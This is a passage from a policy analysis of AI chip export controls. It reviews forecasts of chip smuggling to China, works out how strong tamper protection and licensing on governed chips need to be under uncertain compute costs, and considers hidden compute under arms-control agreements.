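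Grunewald and Aird identified the right smuggling method, though. They described cloud companies that would serve real customers but exist mainly as fronts, buying chips in bulk from manufacturers and sending a large fraction to China, and estimated that such companies could move 14,000 chips in 2025. Investigators now suspect Megaspeed of something similar, and about 50,000 of its chips are missing. Grunewald and Aird's overall forecast was below 14,000, partly because they felt that large-scale smuggling was harder in practice than it looked from outside, and that adjustment made the forecast less accurate.

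They also underestimated the share of chips that smugglers could divert. Their upper limit of 200,000 chips was about 4% of the controlled chips they expected the world to produce in 2025, and their central forecast was about 0.1%. The actual share was roughly 3% of the compute sold that year, according to Epoch's figures. The error is more striking because enforcement tightened after 2023, contrary to their assumption, which should have made smuggling lower than they predicted.

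Grunewald and Aird's cost estimate is the most useful here because it is the only pre-2026 forecast in this group that bears directly on price. They calculated that smuggling would reduce the compute a buyer got per dollar by 3% through these working cloud companies and by 20% through many small shell companies, equivalent to price increases of about 3% and 25%. In late 2025 a smuggled B300 server cost about 1.1 times the US price, which is within that range, although Epoch suggests 1.5 to 2 times for smuggled chips in general. A year later the B300 cost more than five times the US price. They had estimated the lowest price at which smugglers would break even, and warned that sellers might charge much more. A forecast based on smugglers' costs works when smugglers compete for customers, but it gives only a minimum price when chips are scarce.

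Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2025 was very accurate, but they published it with less than four months of the year left. The condition attached to their 2026 forecast didn't fully hold. Most of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's estimate use older imported memory, smuggled memory or the 950PR's slower memory. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but thought it unsuitable for leading models.

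Their estimate of Chinese high-bandwidth memory has held up better so far. They expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, and Epoch estimates 240,000. This is weak confirmation, because the chips differ in design and Epoch relied partly on a later estimate from the same research firm. Still, it suggests that Patel and colleagues were right about the scarce input and wrong about how far Huawei could work around it.

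In 2025, when Beijing was discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20, Patel and colleagues also forecast that it would reverse that policy as soon as Huawei ran out of memory. Huawei still had some in 2026, so the forecast hasn't been fully tested. Beijing's limited approval of H200s in August was a small step toward a reversal, but hundreds of thousands of chips remained in Hong Kong.

Some forecasts of totals have done better. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* started from an estimate that China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, and forecast little change through 2027. ChinaTalk put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including compute rented abroad, which is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch counted worldwide at the end of 2025. Without the rented chips, China's share was about 9%. But even a perfect forecast of this share would have been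 little help in predicting what a Chinese buyer had to pay.

Every forecast in the table was too low. One likely reason is that forecasters started from visible activity and known limits, while smugglers and chipmakers had strong incentives to find ways around those limits. Forecasts of legal imports could be too high, since anyone who relied on Washington's December 2025 approval of H200 sales would have expected far more chips than arrived. Six forecasts, several from the same people, are too few to support a general correction.

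Compute prices rose in 2026, despite more smuggled chips and more Huawei chips than expected, because demand grew faster than supply. A designer who knew about this bias in advance could therefore still have wrongly expected prices to fall. Supply forecasts need to be paired with a forecast of what Chinese companies will want to buy, which none of the forecasts in the table included.

### Dates that should trigger a new forecast

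A forecaster can list in advance the events that would change the result. Only those in the first two entries below fall by the end of January 2027, the month the design freezes in the earlier example.

- **December 2026:** Congress is due to vote on the defence bill that carries the Chip Security Act and new limits on chip sales to China. Presidents Trump and Xi are also due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If the bill passes, scenarios in which Nvidia sells B300-class chips to China within 18 months become very unlikely.
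- **10 to 27 January 2027:** Parts of the US–China trade truce expire on 10 January, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium and other chipmaking minerals to the US ends on 27 January. The dates come from The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Comments on the rental rule close in between, on 19 January. If the truce collapses, the forecaster should give more weight to futures in which every foreign route is expensive.
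- **17 February 2027:** This is 90 days after the rental rule took effect, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that existing suppliers above the threshold need a licence by then to continue. A rise in Chinese rents would suggest that the rule is working. A surge of second-hand B300s in China would suggest that some of the rented compute has moved to the smuggling route.
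- **First quarter of 2027:** Huawei plans to launch the 960DT. The middle path for domestic compute assumes that the price stays near $75,000 per H100-equivalent in 2027. A price near $37,000 would point to the low path and one above $100,000 to the high path. The 960PR is due in the third quarter, and further generations in 2028 and 2029 will allow the same check.
- **During 2027:** CXMT's new Shanghai factory is due to start volume production. If its yield on high-bandwidth memory rises from 20–30% to about 50%, the same wafers will produce roughly twice as many stacks, and the forecaster should lower the cost of domestic chips from 2028.
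- **At any time:** If Beijing releases the H200s held in Hong Kong, or Nvidia resumes licensed sales, the cheapest route could change within weeks. Nvidia's quarterly results, next due in early 2027, are a regular opportunity to check for new sales.

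## How strong should the protection be if the forecast may be wrong?

Suppose a forecaster has considered all the routes and still can't say which way their costs will go. In the earlier example with three invented cost paths, the replacement value of a new governed chip was $50,000 if the cost of other compute stayed constant, $30,000 if it fell and $80,000 if it rose. If the forecaster gives these paths chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average replacement value is $25,000 + $9,000 + $16,000, or $50,000.

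A chip with a break cost of $50,000 fails on the rising path, where an attacker saves $30,000 on every chip it frees. Averaging the paths still gives $50,000 because it offsets this shortfall with surplus strength on the falling path, which doesn't stop attackers on the rising one. A designer who assumed that today's costs would last would also arrive at $50,000, but that agreement doesn't show the figure is high enough.

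| Break cost | Paths on which protection holds | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Falling | 70% |
| $50,000 | Falling and constant | 20% |
| $65,000 | Falling and constant | 20% |
| $80,000 | All three | 0% |

Raising the break cost from $50,000 to $65,000 halves the attacker's saving on the rising path but doesn't make failure any less likely. A real forecast would have many paths instead of three, so each increase would make failure a little less likely.

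A break cost of $50,000 is enough in four cases out of five, so it arguably meets Petrie and Aarne's standard that tampering shouldn't be profitable in most circumstances. It is not enough in the fifth case, when compute is scarcest and a government would most want the controls to work.

### What the extra protection is worth

The choice between $50,000 and $80,000 matters only if costs rise, which has a 20% chance. The stronger protection is therefore worth buying if its extra cost per chip is below 20% of the harm from a freed chip, measured as the most a government would pay to prevent that harm. If the harm is $100,000, the stronger protection is worth buying if it adds less than $20,000 per chip, which is the price of the chip in the earlier example.

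That limit is far too high, because it assumes attackers would free every chip sold. Most buyers would have licences and no reason to tamper. If only one chip in 20 would end up with someone who wanted to free it, the limit falls to $1,000.

A freed chip also doesn't add all of its compute to what the attacker would have had anyway. Suppose an attacker has $800 million to spend on the rising path. If the protection holds, the money buys the compute of 10,000 chips by other routes. If the attacker can free chips for $50,000 each, it gets 16,000. Only 6,000 of those 16,000 chips, or 37.5%, are extra compute. If harm is proportional to compute, the limit falls again, to $375. The full rule is:

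highest worthwhile extra cost per chip = chance that only the stronger protection would hold × share of chips that attackers would free × harm from the extra compute per freed chip

In the example this is 20% × 5% × $37,500 = $375, or just under 2% of the chip's $20,000 price. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers could accept controls that raised costs by 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required them, and 20% with high-level support. In the example, protection is worth having if it adds 1% ($200) to the chip's price but not if it adds 5% ($1,000).

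The limit depends most on the estimate of harm, which is very uncertain. If the chance of rising costs is 40% instead of 20%, the limit doubles from $375 to $750. If the harm is $1 million instead of $100,000, the limit rises from $375 to $3,750.

The extra cost includes chips destroyed by mistake as well as parts. If a tamper sensor wrongly destroys one chip in 1,000 each year, then over six years honest owners lose about $120 per chip sold, a third of the $375.

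### When to plan for the worst case

A designer could instead ignore the probabilities and protect against the most expensive path on the list. This makes sense if the protection costs less than the harm it would prevent if that path came true. In the example, the harm on the rising path is 5% × $37,500, or $1,875 per chip sold, so the designer would pay up to five times as much as before.

Minimax regret is a less extreme rule that minimises the most the designer could lose by choosing wrongly. If the designer buys the stronger protection and other routes to compute don't get more expensive, the loss is the protection's extra cost. If the designer doesn't buy it and other routes do get more expensive, the loss is the harm minus that extra cost. Under this rule, the designer buys the stronger protection whenever its extra cost is less than half the harm.

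| Rule | Highest worthwhile extra cost | Share of chip price |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the paths by their chances | $375 | 1.9% |
| Minimise the largest regret | $940 | 4.7% |
| Protect against the worst path | $1,875 | 9.4% |

The worst-case rule depends heavily on which paths the forecaster thought to list. In late 2025, few people would have listed a fivefold rise in the price of a smuggled B300 server within a year. If the list included a path on which alternative compute cost a net $40,000 a year, the required break cost would rise from $80,000 to $200,000. The only natural limit on the required break cost is the value of the compute to the attacker.

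Weighting each path by its probability is reasonable when harm grows steadily with the number of freed chips and the forecaster has some basis for the probabilities. Ordinary evasion of export controls by companies that want cheaper compute roughly fits these conditions.

The worst-case rule makes more sense when the harm would come all at once. A thousand freed chips might do little damage, while 100,000 would be enough for a typical frontier training run. A disaster from one such run could outweigh everything saved on protection. The rule is also easier to justify when the extra protection is cheap or nobody can strengthen the chip's protection later.

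A designer who distrusts the 20% figure can calculate how likely the rising path must be for the protection to be worth its cost. In the example, protection that costs an extra $200 is worth it if the chance is above about 11%, and protection that costs $1,000 only if the chance is above 53%. Few forecasters could defend 20% over 15% or 25%, but many would be willing to say whether the chance is above 11% or below 53%.

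### What is fixed in silicon and what can change

The designer doesn't have to settle everything at once, because some parts of the protection can change after tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers data centres that face state-backed attackers, requires buyers to agree hardware security features with the chipmaker before tapeout.

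| Part of the protection | When it can change | What a change does |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and built-in keys | Only in chips not yet made | Changes the work needed to free each chip |
| Enclosure around the chip | In later sales, sometimes by retrofit | Adds work and ruins more chips |
| Firmware | After sale, if the chip still checks for genuine updates | Closes software flaws |
| Licence length | With each new licence | Changes how long an intact chip runs after a cut-off |
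| Inspection | At any time, where inspectors have access | Changes the chance of catching tampering |

Shorter licences limit how much compute an owner can get from an intact chip once the regulator stops renewing its licence. They don't raise the break cost, because an attacker who has removed the licence check doesn't need a licence. In his 2025 design, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that an owner who loses the connection to the regulator has time to restore it.

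The hardware can limit how short a chip's licences can be. In the 2024 firmware design, Petrie would record used licences in spare permanent memory, which might amount to only tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used one of 100 bits, a chip with a six-year life would need licences of about 22 days. An owner who had saved ten licences could keep running for about seven months after a cut-off. Petrie would therefore issue new licences only when the chip proves it has used the old ones.

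A chip with rollback protection keeps a counter that only goes up, and it refuses any firmware version below the counter. When the owner installs the manufacturer's fix for a flaw, the counter moves past the old version. But Petrie points out that a chip last updated before the fix stays vulnerable to the flaw indefinitely. An attacker who expects to break chips one day can therefore keep them offline and wait for someone to find a flaw.

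Giving each batch of chips its own licensing key, as Petrie suggests, makes stealing a key less rewarding. Suppose stealing a key costs $50 million and an attacker holds 10,000 chips. If one key covers all the chips, the theft costs $5,000 per chip. If the chips come from ten batches and each key takes a separate theft, the cost rises to $50,000 per chip. This benefit disappears if the regulator stores all ten keys in the same place.

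**Inspection.** Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one finished device in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of catching a compromised batch of 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to chips in use. If inspectors check one chip in 1,000 at random and always recognise tampering, an owner who has tampered with 10,000 chips will almost certainly be caught, but one who has tampered with 100 has about a 90% chance of escaping notice.

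**Stronger revisions.** On the rising path, chips sold at launch need a break cost of $80,000, and those sold two years later need $100,000. The designer could add the last $20,000 in a revised version. But if a new layout takes one to two years to reach the market, a revision started after the first year of sales will cover at most the last year of a three-year run. So it helps to have a stronger version ready before anyone knows whether it will be needed. A designer who waits for a security certificate to expire after five years will be too late to strengthen any chip in that run.

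A manufacturer can change the enclosure faster than the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would destroy the chip with a surge of voltage when sensors detect tampering, and a manufacturer could add these without altering the chip. They also describe scattering thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently under high voltage, through the circuits. Triggering them would disable the chip. The antifuses would be harder for an attacker to avoid, but the designer has to include them from the start.

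CNAS notes that governments needn't use the controls as soon as the chips contain them. Waiting can make strong protection affordable. Suppose the stronger protection adds $100 to the cost of making a chip and would cost its owner another $500 in delays, paperwork and false alarms. The $600 total is well above the $375 limit. If the regulator switches on the burdensome part only when other routes to compute become more expensive, which has a 20% chance of happening, the expected cost is $100 + 20% × $500, or $200, and the protection is worth buying.

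This works only if whoever has the chip can't refuse the change, since an attacker won't install an update that makes its chips harder to use. The chip therefore needs some working control from the day of sale, such as a licence that the regulator can make conditional on installing updates. Otherwise, the regulator can strengthen the protection only on chips held by people who cooperate.

### Petrie's two designs

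Petrie's two papers are near opposite ends of this range. In 2024 he proposed adding licences to existing chips through firmware, as a stopgap until chips with stronger hardware arrived. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and hoped that manufacturers could install it on new and already-sold chips within a year. The design uses security features that Nvidia's documentation suggests the H100 already has. Petrie meant it to withstand altered firmware, reused licences and one licence copied to many chips. He accepted that physical attacks could defeat it, but expected them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

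The 2025 design builds nearly all the protection into the silicon. Each of thousands of security blocks controls a small circuit that the chip needs, such as a switch that sends data left or right. The block produces a random number, and once the regulator signs it, the circuit works for a set number of operations. If enough blocks stop, the chip's calculations come out wrong.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging nearby circuits. Petrie argues that the most common ion-beam tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the tiny features of modern AI chips. The attacker he mainly considers is the secret billion-dollar project described earlier, and he treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case.

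Petrie allows fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this limit is tight once each block must also resist voltage glitches and attackers who measure its power use. But even if these defences made every block four times as big, 10,000 blocks would use only 2% of the transistors. Checking the design and making sure faulty blocks don't stop honest owners' chips from working would probably cost more than the silicon.

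Petrie reports no tested break cost for either design. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no working prototype of a hardware off-switch. In the newer *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting monitoring devices on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre, so that inspectors could later check what went through. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, which suggests they haven't built one yet. The devices would help reveal forbidden work but wouldn't stop anyone from using a chip.

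Evidence about enclosures is also thin. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

The designer is therefore uncertain about both sides of the comparison. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the true break cost is half what the designer intended, and a 25% chance that it is double. A chip designed to cost $50,000 to break then fails with a 35% chance instead of 20%, and one designed to cost $80,000 fails with a 17.5% chance instead of never. The stronger design still cuts the risk by 17.5 percentage points, nearly as much as before, so the case for buying it still holds, but it no longer covers every path.

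### Grading protection by destination

A single worldwide level of protection will be too strong for some buyers and too weak for others, because their alternatives differ. CNAS proposed that the US Commerce Department license exports to different regions according to a chip's security features, and rely on those features in harder settings only after testing. Burga proposed a cap of 200 H100-equivalents a year for each company in riskier countries, rising to 1,700 if the chips had certified protection. These countries would include India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand.

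The US has since rescinded the rule that Burga wanted to amend, so the proposal would need a new legal basis. A cap also does little to raise a smuggler's costs directly. A buyer who wanted 10,000 unprotected chips would need 50 companies instead of six, and at $5,000 each they would add only $25 per chip. The cap helps by giving a regulator more chances to notice suspicious companies.

Grading protection by country is difficult mainly because chips can be moved. Suppose a chip sold in China needs a break cost of $80,000, and smuggling one in from a neighbouring country costs $15,000. Because attackers ruin some of the chips they try to break, smuggling adds about $21,400 to the cost of each success. The version sold next door therefore needs a break cost of about $58,600. Its protection can be weaker only by the amount smuggling adds to the attacker's costs, so a country with cheap smuggling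 routes needs nearly the same grade as China.

It may be better to make one strongly protected chip for every market and vary only the licence length and inspection frequency. Buyers in low-risk countries could have longer licences and fewer inspections than other buyers. The manufacturer wouldn't have to design several versions, and a diverted chip would still have its full physical protection.

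Burga and CNAS disagree about selling AI chips to China. Burga would not sell them to China or Russia even with strong controls, because a determined state might get around the controls. The break-cost formula somewhat supports this view. A state could develop one method and share it with every company, so the break cost in the earlier example would be close to its floor of about $32,900. CNAS was more open to sales and suggested that Commerce could relax its policy for lower-risk Chinese customers as a reward for better chip security.

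The better policy depends on what would otherwise happen. Selling a governed chip is riskier than selling none, but safer than selling the unprotected H200s that Washington approved for Chinese companies in 2026.

### Whether strong controls make the alternatives cheaper

A designer who strengthens the protection in case other routes to compute get more expensive might make that outcome less likely. If strong controls sent buyers to Huawei, their orders would help pay for new Chinese factories, and compute made in China would eventually get cheaper. The protection would then be stronger than necessary, and the people it was meant to exclude would have more compute.

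Burga makes a similar argument against blanket export bans, saying they push demand towards foreign chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development, while lax ones allow persistent evasion. Both arguments concern who may buy chips, so they are only indirect evidence about how buyers would react to better-protected chips.

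A licensed buyer would notice the strength of the protection day to day only if it slowed the chip or caused false alarms, but would care that a foreign government could switch the chip off. Stronger protection makes that threat more credible, because an importing country could probably remove a weak off-switch in a crisis. Ansari expects such countries to resist remote disablement for this reason.

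Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip, so that no single government could cut off a buyer. This would reassure importers but make the chip much less useful for US export controls, because another state could license a buyer that the United States had refused.

The effect in China would probably be small, because Beijing was already limiting imports of H200s that had no such controls. Other countries are more likely to be deterred, but Huawei can barely supply its own market, so most of them have few alternatives for now. Being able to sell governed chips where governments would otherwise ban sales could even reduce demand for Chinese ones.

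The designer can account for this effect by using the probabilities that would apply after the choice. Suppose the stronger protection lowers the chance of rising costs from 20% to 10%. The most it is worth paying for that protection then falls from $375 to about $190, and protection that adds 1% to the chip's price becomes a borderline purchase. If the controls also made domestic compute cheaper for everyone, the harm from that extra compute would count against them too.

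### When the compute has to stay secret

The cost comparison may understate the protection needed under an arms-control agreement. A state that has promised not to train certain models can't simply buy the cheapest compute, because inspectors might see the purchase or the data centre. It needs secret compute, and may pay much more for it. If it would spend $10 billion to use 50,000 governed chips secretly, each chip is worth $200,000 to it, far above the $80,000 on the rising path.

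The protection should be compared with the cheapest secret route to compute, which might not be very expensive at first. A state could keep some of its old unprotected chips off the register. China will probably hold 3 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and hiding 100,000 of them, or one in 30, would be enough for a typical frontier training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. To stay below that size, the state would have to split the chips among at least ten sites and train one model across all of them, which developers have so far done only with much smaller models.

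Hidden chips could also escape a search of company records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the others belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will become unworkable before monitoring registered ones does.

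The secret route should become more expensive as the old chips wear out or inspectors get better at finding them. Registering more old chips therefore means that governed chips need stronger protection. Eventually the replacement value could rise to what the secret compute is worth to the state.

But tampering also has to stay secret. Besides the register and random inspections described earlier, Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for violations, and owners would have to install approved updates every three months or so. If a state tampered with 50,000 chips in registered data centres, checking even one in every 10,000 chips at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. This supports Ansari's standard for states, that tampering should leave evidence.

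But inspectors would have to recognise what they saw. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, and that a state that helped design the chips could plant a subtle weakness in them.

A state could also claim that it had lost the 50,000 chips in a fire or an accident. Inspectors can't examine missing chips, so the regulator's main defence is to withhold their licences, and the break cost matters again. The secret value of $200,000 should set the standard here, because a single training run could cause the harm and the worst-case rule therefore fits better than an average. Aarne and Petrie would also require owners to send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make large unexplained losses harder to excuse.

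A state that openly leaves the agreement no longer needs secrecy, but speed still matters. Strong protection slows the state down if it starts looking for a way around the protection only on the day it leaves. But if the state has secretly prepared a method in advance, strong protection helps it, because its rival's chips stay restricted while the rival looks for its own method. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements under which chips only report what they have done would probably be more stable than ones under which chips enforce the rules.
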